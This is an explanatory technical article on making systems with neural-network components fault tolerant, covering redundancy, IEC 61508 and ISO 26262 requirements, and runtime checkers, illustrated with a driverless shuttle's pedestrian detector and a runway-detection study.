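# Checkers, redundancy and reconfiguration for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

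## Faults, redundancy and learned components

A safety-critical system, such as flight controls, railway signals or a reactor's emergency shutdown, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Nobody can build such a system without defects, so engineers also design it to tolerate the defects that remain. They add a part that checks another part's work, run several channels in parallel, or keep a spare ready. This is called fault tolerance, and the added parts are called redundancy.

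Most of the methods date from when components were either hardware, which wears out, or software that programmers wrote line by line. Designers now also put learned components in these systems, usually neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists medical imaging, self-driving vehicles and avionics among the uses. Learned components make mistakes for reasons other than wear or programmer error, and redundancy that works against one cause can be useless against another. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, prefers designing the architecture to survive a component's failure over relying only on improving the component's quality. According to the report, machine learning does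 not change the principles of safe architecture, but it makes it harder to guarantee how reliable the components are and how they fail.

A driverless shuttle bus, for example, travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A camera at the front supplies images to a neural network, which turns each image into a list of obstacles and their positions. A conventional program reads the list and applies the brakes when something lies in the path. The shuttle also carries a radar, which measures distance and speed from radio echoes. The designers can use the radar in a second channel, meaning a second set of elements that can detect obstacles on its own. If the shuttle brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², it stops in 3 seconds and 22.5 metres. Every tenth of a second of delay before braking adds 1.5 metres.

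### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which mean much the same in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, including its stored information and physical condition, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

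Suppose the shuttle's computer stores the distance to the nearest obstacle as a whole number of metres in binary, and the memory cell for the digit worth 64 has stuck at 1. The stuck cell is the fault. While the obstacle is 70 metres away, that digit should be 1 anyway, so the stored number is right and the fault is dormant. One second later the obstacle is 55 metres away and the memory holds 119, which is an error. If the braking program brakes only when the stored distance is below 40 metres, it will never brake, because the stored number cannot fall below 64. The shuttle then drives into the obstacle, which is the failure.

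Many errors never cause a failure. The computer may overwrite the wrong number before anything uses it, or a second channel may supply the right one. Redundancy is a deliberate way of breaking the chain between error and failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the chain also repeats from one level to the next. The failure of a memory chip is a fault in the computer that contains it, and the failure of obstacle detection is a fault in the shuttle. Whether something is called a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

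### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

The stuck memory cell leads to a random hardware failure. The term comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, and covers failures that occur at a random time and result from degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, found this definition incomplete because stray photons can flip a bit in memory when nothing has worn out. Engineers usually count such disturbances as random hardware failures too. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but the failure rate may be predictable, which allows engineers to calculate probabilities (IADC Lexicon, *Random Failure*).

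A systematic failure is, in the IEC's words, "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation removes it. If the shuttle's requirements give 60 cm as the height of the lowest obstacle, and the programmers therefore discard anything lower, the shuttle will fail to brake for a 50 cm high toddler sitting in the road. Every other shuttle in the fleet will fail in the same way each time, and replacing the computer will not prevent it.

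The two kinds of failure call for different redundancy. If one computer wears out, an identical second one probably still works, but if both run the program with the 60 cm rule, both discard the toddler. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical channels against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They require separately designed channels against design faults that reproduce reliably. They add that when a design fault surfaces only under rare combinations of timing and internal state, returning to an earlier state and retrying can be enough.

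### Four arrangements

In a checker with fallback, one component checks at runtime whether the main channel's input, internal state or output is acceptable. When it rejects the main channel, a simpler function or a safe action takes over. On the shuttle, that could be a short program that only brakes.

A duplex system compares two channels, for example a camera with its network and a radar with its own software. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which.

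A multiplex system has three or more channels and combines their outputs, often by majority vote. If the shuttle had lidar (distance measurement by laser) as a third channel, two channels that detected a pedestrian could outvote a camera channel that missed the pedestrian.

Reconfiguration changes which components a running system uses. The shuttle's computer might isolate a faulty camera and start a spare, or continue slowly on radar alone.

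### Stopping and carrying on

The choice of an adequate arrangement depends partly on whether the system has a safe state within reach. A fail-safe system goes to that state when it detects a fault. For the shuttle this normally means braking to a standstill, so a duplex system may be enough, because the shuttle can stop without determining which channel is right. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function despite the fault. An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so its flight controls must keep working until it lands, possibly hours later, or it will be lost. Detecting that two channels disagree is of little use in that case, because the aircraft still needs a correct output.

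Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and a fail-stop system as one whose failures are all halts. A shuttle that stops on a level crossing is still in danger. The brakes and steering must also work during the 3 seconds it takes to stop, so even a shuttle that responds to faults by stopping needs them to be fail-operational for at least that long.

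The degraded mode lies between the two, with the system offering only some of its services. At 5 m/s the shuttle needs 2.5 metres to brake instead of 22.5, so a radar with modest range might be enough. Passengers still reach their destination, which matters commercially because nobody will ride a shuttle that stops whenever there is doubt, even if it is safe.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a safety function must be, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. A level applies to a function, such as "brake when an obstacle is in the path", and so to everything that performs it, from the camera to the brakes. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. Road vehicles have their own similar scale, ASIL A to D.

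For functions that run continuously or are called on frequently, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The second column below gives these ranges as reproduced in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008). The other columns convert the upper end of each range to years of continuous running and show what it means for a fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each drive 10 hours a day.

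| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One system running without pause, at the upper limit | Fleet of 1,000 shuttles, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years | one in 27 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years | one in 2.7 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years | about 4 a year |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years | about 37 a year |

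A separate table covers functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and gives their probability of failure on demand. Obstacle detection on a moving shuttle runs continuously, so the hourly figures apply.

The count includes only dangerous failures, which are those that could put the safety-related system into a hazardous state or a state in which it fails to function. Ladkin rightly complains that the standard defines neither state, but the main cases are still fairly clear for the shuttle. Missing a pedestrian is a dangerous failure, while braking for a shadow usually is not, although a car behind could run into the shuttle.

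A failure rate per hour suits worn memory cells but not the 60 cm rule, which fails every time a low obstacle appears and never otherwise. The level therefore also affects how rigorously developers have to meet the standard's requirements, as the automation company Omron describes in its notes on the standard. IEC 61508 relies on this graded rigour in specification, design and testing, rather than on a measured failure rate, to guard against systematic failures.

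### How a learned component differs from written software

Training a network means adjusting numbers. The shuttle's network is a long, fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, and it contains a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. In supervised learning, the usual method for such a task, people first label a large collection of images, marking for instance where there is a pedestrian. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries, describe the training set as pairs of an input xᵢ and a label uᵢ. The network computes a function h(x, θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. A loss function L measures how far an output is from its label, and the training program changes θ step by step to make the average loss over the n images small:

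(1/n) · Σ L(h(xᵢ, θ), uᵢ)

When further training steps bring no useful improvement, the developers stop, test the result and freeze the weights, so the network no longer learns once it is in the shuttle. Delseny and colleagues restrict their analysis to this offline learning as a reasonable first step towards certification. A network that went on learning in traffic would drift from the behaviour its developers had tested.

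Even careful training leaves a gap between the function the developers want and the one they get. Delseny and colleagues divide this gap into three parts. First, there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the wanted function exactly. Second, the training images are only a sample of what a shuttle will meet. Third, the search for good weights may not find the best ones. Machine-learning specialists call these gaps "errors", which can cause confusion, because in dependability terms they are closer to faults. They are in the product when it leaves the factory and lie dormant until a particular image activates them.

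The resulting failures are systematic. A frozen network performs a fixed calculation, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose the training set contained hardly any people behind large umbrellas, and the network fails to detect one. If the camera takes 20 images a second, the shuttle moves 75 cm before the next image, which looks almost the same, so the network probably misses the person again. Every shuttle with the same weights has the same weakness, and only a design change, usually new training, will remove it. The processor running the network can still suffer random hardware failures. The studies cited in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition found that deep networks are fairly insensitive to one kind, the transient bit errors known as soft errors.

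A network's mistakes can look random from outside, and Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to classical software. For a frozen network, though, the chance lies in which images the developers happened to collect and which images the network happens to encounter on the road. A failure rate like those quoted for chips would therefore describe the network together with a particular mixture of conditions, and would be only as accurate as the developers' knowledge of that mixture. Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry daylight and 1 in 100 in rain at dusk. If 1% of encounters take place in rain at dusk, it misses about 2 in 10,000 overall. If a new timetable raises that share to 20%, it misses about 21 in 10,000, a tenfold increase with the same weights.

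Testing is harder as well, because there is no complete specification to test against. Programmers can specify that the shuttle must brake for pedestrians, but they turned to training because they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the choice of training data replaces a detailed specification, and the requirements are only implicit in the collection. A tester who finds the umbrella case therefore cannot point to the statement that the network violates, or show that the list of cases is complete. The network cannot learn what is absent from the data, and it will probably learn what is present, though not always perfectly.

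An engineer who finds a failure in written software can trace it to the instruction that caused it. In the 60 cm example, one edit to that instruction corrects the failure. In the umbrella example, every line of code may be correct, and the mistake comes from the combined effect of a very large number of weights, none of which is wrong by itself. The developers can add umbrella images and train again. But the new images influence the whole network, including what it had learned from data added to deal with other risks, so the developers have to test those cases again.

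If a network fails to detect a person behind an umbrella, two computers running the same frozen network on the same image will both miss the person, and comparing their outputs will reveal no fault. Radar may still detect the person because it uses echoes and does not depend on the training images.

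## What the industrial and automotive standards in force require

IEC 61508 has seven parts. Parts 1 to 4 are mandatory for anyone claiming compliance, and Parts 5 to 7 contain guidance (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). Part 2 covers hardware and Part 3 covers software. The edition in force dates from 2010, but voting on a third edition of Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

The two parts require different evidence. Hardware developers must calculate how often their product will fail dangerously. Software has only systematic failures, so its developers must instead show that they worked with enough rigour.

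### Hardware: failure rates and fault tolerance

Hardware developers divide the failure rate of each element, such as a sensor or a controller, into three parts. Some failures are safe (λS), for example one that makes the shuttle brake for no reason. Automatic tests detect some of the dangerous ones (λDD) and miss the rest (λDU). Two ratios follow:

Diagnostic coverage = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

Safe failure fraction = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

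Suppose the computer that processes the shuttle's radar signals has 1,000 failures per billion hours, of which 400 are safe and 600 dangerous, and its self-tests detect 540 of the dangerous ones. Its diagnostic coverage is 540/600, or 90%, and its safe failure fraction is 940/1,000, or 94%. If the shuttle always stops in time after a detected failure, only the 60 undetected dangerous failures count toward the dangerous failure rate, which is then 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range for SIL 3.

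Because such estimates can be wrong, Part 2 also sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults the hardware must survive without losing the safety function. The minimum depends on the SIL, the safe failure fraction and the complexity of the element. For a complex element, such as one with a microprocessor, a safe failure fraction from 90% to just below 99% permits at most SIL 2 with a fault tolerance of 0, SIL 3 with 1 and SIL 4 with 2. The single radar computer can therefore support only SIL 2, even though its failure rate is low enough for SIL 3. For SIL 3, the designers need a second computer that can perform the safety function alone. The minimum applies to each element separately, according to exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance*, so duplicating the computer does not make up for a weak sensor.

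### Software: techniques graded by SIL

According to its abstract, Part 3 applies to any software that forms part of a safety-related system (IEC, 2010). Its annexes list techniques for each phase of development and grade each technique for each SIL. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, NR means not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. Developers may omit an HR technique or use an NR one only if they justify the decision and agree it with the assessor.

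Part 3 also has an informal scale for how rigorously developers apply a technique, given in The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023). R1 covers techniques with few or no objective criteria for success, such as field trials. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a measured share of the code that tests must execute. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. R1 is enough for SIL 1 and 2, SIL 3 requires R2 where it is available, and SIL 4 requires the highest rigour available.

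A team that applies the techniques for SIL 3 may claim that its software is good enough for a SIL 3 function without measuring a failure rate.

The exception is existing software with a long record of use, for which The 61508 Association asks assessors to compare the record with the SIL figures. Showing with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours of use without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles driving 10 hours a day would need about eight years to reach that total. The earlier use must also resemble the new use, and a developer who wants to count several releases as one must justify this quantitatively. Developers who retrain a network every few months will struggle to collect enough hours on anything that counts as one release.

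### Why a trained network fits neither track

Part 2 applies as usual to the ordinary chips that run the shuttle's network, but it does not help with the weights. The network's error rate in tests is not a hardware failure rate. Suppose the network misses 2 pedestrians in 10,000, and the shuttle comes upon 20 pedestrians in its path per hour. Treated as a hardware failure rate, the resulting 0.004 misses per hour would be 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1. A second computer with the same weights would raise the hardware fault tolerance from 0 to 1 but would not prevent any of these misses.

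The network is also software, so Part 3 applies, but most of its techniques are meant for logic that a person wrote. The network's weights are data, and Part 3 has a clause on data that adapt existing software to a new application. However, that clause is about control equipment that an engineer configures for a particular plant, with settings the engineer chooses and can check. The 61508 Association's guide currently has no assessment requirements for the clause.

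### Fault tolerance in Table A.2

Table A.2 of Part 3 lists techniques for software architecture, including those for fault tolerance. Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, interprets each row of this table for AI. The annex covers only AI elements that existing standards can handle, which the technical report calls Class I. A pedestrian detector whose requirements nobody can fully specify would hardly qualify, although the annex uses pedestrian detection as an example.

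| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | Interpretation for AI in TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | – | R | HR | HR | Check for shifted inputs, new objects and changed rules |
| Diverse monitor, same computer | – | R | R | – | Conventional program or different AI |
| Diverse monitor, separate computer | – | R | R | HR | As above |
| Diverse redundancy, same specification | – | – | – | R | Several different networks that vote |
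| Diverse redundancy, different specifications | – | – | R | HR | As above |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR | Degrade when an output is less certain |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR | Under review |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR | Under review |

Fault detection in ordinary software checks for problems such as impossible values and late results. The checks that TR 5469 suggests for AI look instead for changes in the surroundings. For example, a new type of scooter on the road may mean that the shuttle's training data is out of date, even though the shuttle itself has no fault.

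The monitors and the two kinds of diverse redundancy are among several alternatives, of which developers normally need only one. Another is failure assertion programming, in which the program checks conditions that should always hold, such as that no distance is negative. Failure assertion programming is highly recommended at SIL 4, the highest level, so even there a team can satisfy this part of the table without a second software channel.

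Where developers build two versions, the table favours different specifications over a shared one. Two programs based on the same 60 cm requirement will both discard the toddler, however different their code. TR 5469 has a single entry for all four rows, so it does not make this distinction. It sensibly recommends considering differences in the training data as well as in the algorithms and the hardware. But training data largely replace the specification, so two networks trained on the same images are much like two programs written from the same specification. The table has no recommendation for that arrangement below SIL 4.

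Graceful degradation normally means keeping the most important functions when something fails. In TR 5469, the trigger is a drop in the certainty of an output. This only works if the network's certainty drops when its output is wrong. One common measure of certainty is an input's distance from the boundary between two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki warn in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) that this measure becomes less reliable for rare inputs. The shuttle needs the measure most for those inputs.

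TR 5469 also accepts retrying, on the grounds that slight changes in the input provide a kind of redundancy. Retrying may help when the network misses a pedestrian in a single image, but it is unlikely to help with the person behind the umbrella. More puzzlingly, the annex calls stateless design "not appropriate" for AI, although a frozen network that processes each image separately keeps no state between images and so seems to be a good example of one.

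Dynamic reconfiguration in Table A.2 means moving software onto the resources that still work after a failure. The example in TR 5469, a robot that changes its own weights as it learns, is not reconfiguration in this sense. That example does not apply to the shuttle, whose network is frozen, but the table's entry would cover a program that reassigned the shuttle's tasks among its remaining computers.

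### Whether the AI row is a general ban

The row on artificial intelligence concerns AI that corrects faults, as its title indicates. It would apply if the shuttle's radar failed and a network estimated the missing distances so that the shuttle could drive on. It would not apply to the network that finds obstacles in camera images, because that network is not correcting a fault. The row's influence nevertheless extends well beyond fault correction, because it is commonly read as covering AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises it as advice against using AI at any level above SIL 1.

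Part 7's description of the technique supports the narrower reading. It concerns systems that forecast and correct faults during operation, and Analog Devices itself quotes a passage from it that recommends AI for supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". The description also assumes that the AI's rules can come directly from the specification and that developers can check them against it. That fits the expert systems of the 1990s, which applied rules written by people, much better than it fits a trained network. TR 5469 also supports the narrower reading, since there would be little reason to interpret all the other techniques for AI, including AI monitors, if one row had already excluded AI.

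Even without a ban, the network has to meet the rest of Part 3. Analog Devices objects to AI mainly because it is too complex and not deterministic. The objection about determinism doesn't apply to a frozen network, but the one about complexity is harder to dismiss, because the standard relies on people understanding the software and finding its faults before it goes into service.

### What carries over in the car standard

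ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and its Part 6 covers software. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki went through all of Part 6 to see which requirements still made sense for supervised learning. Their assessment is of historical interest because it covers the first edition, from 2011, which ISO replaced at the end of 2018, but it shows in unusual detail where Part 6 is difficult to apply to supervised learning.

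The 2011 edition listed 83 software methods, and Salay and Czarnecki identified two obstacles to using them. There may be no complete specification, and people may be unable to interpret the model. For each obstacle, they calculated the share of verification methods (mostly software reviews and analyses) and the share of testing methods that would still work. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

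| Situation | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. That combination was not scored, but it cannot do better than the lower figure in each column, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing would remain.

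The methods for fault tolerance carried over best to machine learning. A range check on outputs works as well on a network as on a written program. Plausibility checks and external monitors need at least a partial specification, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This rule cannot identify a pedestrian, but it can reveal some wrong answers. Designers can also run different types of model side by side or train them on different data. ISO 26262 highly recommended graceful degradation at ASIL C and D, and independent parallel channels only at ASIL D.

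The coding rules were the least applicable to neural networks. Limits on pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and a ban on functions that call themselves have no counterpart in a network. Some tests had to be adapted. For example, testers can randomly alter a network's weights instead of injecting a fault into a program. Part 6 also requires a careful assessment of every failed test, at every ASIL. Programmers can correct conventional software until it passes all known tests, but a trained model usually fails some.

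Salay and Czarnecki therefore proposed that developers should use machine learning only for requirements they cannot fully specify, such as "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters." They would leave "detect obstacles within 10 meters" to a conventional program with sensors such as radar or lidar. This is a good rule for the shuttle, which has to brake for walls as well as people. But an obstacle may be harder to specify than they suggest, since the program still has to tell a concrete block from a drifting plastic bag.

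### Assumptions that fail

Both standards assume that developers can write down what the software must do and check each stage of the work against the previous one. TR 5469 describes it as doubtful that anyone can define every case of a pedestrian, and gives a person in a wheelchair as an example. It adds that some AI functions don't have this problem. IEC 61496, a standard for protective equipment on machinery, divides person detection into measurable requirements that apply to any detection technology. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a given tolerance. Such requirements are practical in a factory, where the operator controls what enters the danger zone, but nobody has that control over a street.

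Part 3 also assumes that reviewers can inspect the code and that testers can measure how much of it they have executed. According to TR 5469, coding rules still apply to the software libraries that run a network but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Statement coverage can mislead because a deep network typically has no branching statements. A single photograph of an empty road can execute practically every line of code, so a tester can report nearly 100% coverage without having shown the network a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki mention substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts how many of the network's units the test images activate, but activating a unit does not show that the network's answer was right.

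Diagnostic coverage depends on a list of the ways hardware can fail. Engineers know that a memory cell can stick or flip, and can estimate how often, so they know what a coverage of 90% is a percentage of. No such list exists for a neural network. If a checker catches 90% of the missed pedestrians in a test set, that figure applies only to the misses the testers happened to collect. TR 5469 suggests analysing faults in the data sets, the model and the learning process, but it claims completeness only at the level of abstraction the analysts choose. The processor and memory can pass all their self-tests while the network misses a person behind an umbrella.

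Developers usually argue that two channels are independent because they have separated them and built them differently. The 61508 Association's guide calls for separate memory, processor time and inputs and outputs, so that less critical software cannot disturb the safety function. ABB, which makes safety controllers, describes diverse redundancy in terms of different components, algorithms, electronics and design methods. ISO 26262 allows developers to split an ASIL between two sufficiently independent elements. Separation and diverse design do not guarantee that two networks will make different mistakes. Two companies that share no code may both train on the same public collection of street images, and if it contains hardly any people behind umbrellas, both networks may miss the same person.

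## How a checker detects a wrong output

A checker doesn't have the right answer while the system is running, so it has to work from the network's input, values inside the network, the output or a second sensor. How well it can detect a wrong output depends largely on whether judging an answer is easier than producing one.

### When checking is easier than doing

Suppose a planning program steers the shuttle around parked cars. The planner may compare thousands of possible paths for comfort, speed and traffic rules. A checker only has to test whether the chosen path stays at least 1 metre from every obstacle on the list. With 30 points on the path and 20 obstacles, that takes 600 distance comparisons. Programmers can write this check from a complete specification and test it by conventional methods, even if the planner is a neural network.

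The rule assumes that the list is complete. If the network has missed a pedestrian, a path through the pedestrian passes all 600 comparisons. The checker could notice the omission in the same image only by finding pedestrians itself, which is the task the developers chose a network for.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation for why traditional safety monitors fit computer vision poorly. Such monitors work when engineers can express hazards as rules and measure the relevant conditions. But engineers can hardly write a safety rule about the value of one neuron, and they have no straightforward alternative to a neural network for complex vision tasks. Most checkers for perception therefore look for signs that often accompany errors, such as a strange image or a low confidence score.

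### Checks on the input

An operating-domain check compares measured conditions with fixed limits. On the shuttle, it could read the satellite position, the speed, a rain sensor and the clock, and reject the network's output when the shuttle leaves its approved route or the rain becomes too heavy. Engineers can verify such rules thoroughly. But the check misses every error that occurs within the limits, such as failing to detect a person behind an umbrella in light rain. It also cannot enforce limits on anything the sensors don't measure. Dario and colleagues had this problem with a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. Its operating domain required clear daylight without fog, but their data included no weather records, so their check covered only the aircraft's position and orientation.

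An out-of-distribution detector instead compares each input with the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple one that computes four properties of an image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each property they fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, to the values in the training images. Let pⱼ(x) be the value of property j in image x, and let Fⱼ be the cumulative form of the fitted curve, which gives the share of training images expected to have a lower value. The rule then amounts to a score and a threshold q:

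s(x) = the smallest of Fⱼ(pⱼ(x)) and 1 − Fⱼ(pⱼ(x)) over all four properties

Reject x if s(x) < q

With q = 1%, the detector rejects an image that would rank among the darkest 1% or brightest 1% of the training images, and it applies the same rule to the other three properties. An ordinary image therefore has a 2% chance of failing on each property. If the four properties were independent, the detector would reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of ordinary images. A smaller q reduces that share but lets more strange images through.

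None of the four properties describes what is in the picture, so a person behind an umbrella barely affects them, although fog changes them a lot. More elaborate detectors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, and reject images that it rebuilds badly. These can respond to unfamiliar content as well as unfamiliar lighting. Even so, an unusual image is only a rough sign that the answer is wrong, because networks handle many unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

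### Checks inside the network

Some checkers examine the network's intermediate values. To build a box-abstraction monitor, developers run the training images through the network and record the values in one layer for every correct detection. They group similar sets of values and define a box for each group by the minimum and maximum of each value. At runtime, the monitor rejects a detection if its set of values does not fit in any box. This check is fast and does not require retraining the network. However, the monitor cannot check an image in which the network detects nothing, because it examines only the values behind each detection.

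Other checkers estimate how uncertain the network is. A classifier usually gives each class i a probability pᵢ. The checker can reject answers whose highest probability is below a threshold, or whose entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is too high. Entropy rises as the probabilities become more similar. A checker can also run several differently trained networks, or run one network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off, and measure how much the outputs disagree. Ten runs take roughly ten times as much computation, which matters when the next image arrives in a twentieth of a second.

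All these methods can fail because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, cite research showing that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. In their own experiments, decision trees gave every answer a probability of 1, so a threshold of 0.8 rejected none of them.

Object detectors normally discard candidates with low scores. The runway detector, for example, discarded everything below 0.695. A missed pedestrian may be among the discarded candidates with a score of, say, 0.5, and a checker could still find it there. If the network produced no candidate for the pedestrian, the checker has no score to read.

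### Checks on the output

A plausibility check tests whether the output is physically possible. If the network's list shows a pedestrian 10 metres from where the same pedestrian was a tenth of a second earlier, the implied speed is 100 m/s, and at least one of the positions must be wrong. A safety rule tests whether the output could lead to harm. For example, the shuttle must be able to stop before the nearest listed obstacle. If it brakes at 5 m/s² and the obstacle is 10 metres ahead, its speed can be at most √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s. Both checks are easy to program and catch some false positions and dangerous plans, but neither can detect a pedestrian who never appears on the list.

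A checker can detect some missed objects by comparing successive outputs. A pedestrian who was 20 metres ahead in one image and has vanished in the next has probably not left the road. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor that makes this kind of comparison on a shuttle's pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector was required to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these. In one, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area. In 1.5 seconds the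 shuttle would travel 22.5 metres, its entire braking distance.

The monitor's detection of 29 out of 31 failures is weak evidence, because Yang and Wang counted failures with the same rule that the monitor enforces. In the two cases it missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. They propose an additional rule that an actual pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can apply that rule because it has the true identity of each object, which a shuttle on the road lacks. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, which with 95% confidence puts the true rate below 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, there could still be two false alarms an hour.

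To catch a missed pedestrian, a consistency check also needs an earlier detection of that pedestrian. If the network has never detected the person behind the umbrella, that person was never on the list, so the check has no disappearance to flag.

### Checks against another sensor

A radar check can detect an obstacle that the network has missed, even when the network's obstacle list is empty. It compares radar echoes from the shuttle's path with the list and raises an alarm when a strong echo matches no listed obstacle. The check does not have to identify the object, so it is simpler to build than a complete second channel that could drive the shuttle.

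The check misses people whose echo is weak or merges with that of a parked van. It also raises false alarms for harmless metal objects, such as drain covers. Designers can suppress weak or stationary echoes to prevent these alarms, but this may also remove a person standing still in the road from the radar data.

### Missed errors and false alarms

An obstacle gets past both the network and the checker with probability

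P(network misses it) × P(checker misses it, given that the network has missed it)

Suppose the network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the checker misses 1% of those cases, 1 obstacle in a million goes undetected. If it misses 30% of them because both tend to fail in the same scenes, 3 in 100,000 go undetected, which is 30 times as many. The checker's miss rate on these cases is easy to get wrong. A checker may detect 99% of all pedestrians but only 70% of those the network misses, since these are mostly small, dark or half hidden.

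False alarms add up quickly because the checker makes so many judgements. Suppose it examines 10 images a second from the shuttle's camera. If it raises one false alarm per 10,000 images and the shuttle stops each time, the shuttle will stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. To average at most one unnecessary stop in a 10-hour day, the developers must reduce the rate to 1 in 360,000 images.

Genuine alarms are far rarer. If the shuttle encounters 20 obstacles an hour and the network misses 1 in 10,000, it misses one about every 500 hours. At one false alarm per 10,000 images, the checker raises 1,800 false alarms in that time. Anyone who responds to these alarms will soon assume they are false, and developers will be tempted to raise the threshold.

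Another option is to require two alarms in a row before the shuttle stops. This would reduce false alarms from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million only if false alarms in successive images were independent. The real gain is much smaller, because a shadow that triggers an alarm in one image will usually trigger another a tenth of a second later. The shuttle also travels another 1.5 metres before braking for each additional image required.

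### The landing study

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of checker on one task. They trained a small object detector to find the runway in synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the 12,212 images intended for training met their definition of the operating domain, so they discarded the rest. They then tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training images.

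The detector got 20.2% of the test images wrong, partly because the criterion was strict. The predicted and true boxes had to overlap by at least 70% of their combined area, whereas most studies require 50%. An image with a loosely drawn box therefore counted as wrong, just like one where the detector missed the runway.

One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the permitted approach path, another was the four-property detector described above, and the third was a box-abstraction monitor. The study gives its results as shares of all images. The table converts them into shares of the images with wrong outputs and shares of those with correct outputs.

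| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| Operating domain and internal values | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did hardly better than chance. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would also reject about 20% of those the detector got wrong and 20% of those it got right. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly more likely to reject an image when the detector was wrong. With all three running, the detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images they let through, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

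Together, the three monitors catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other, but three unrelated random filters with the same individual scores would together catch about 51%, slightly more than the monitors did. The operating-domain monitor has another justification, which is to keep the system out of conditions it wasn't designed for, whether or not the detector can cope with them.

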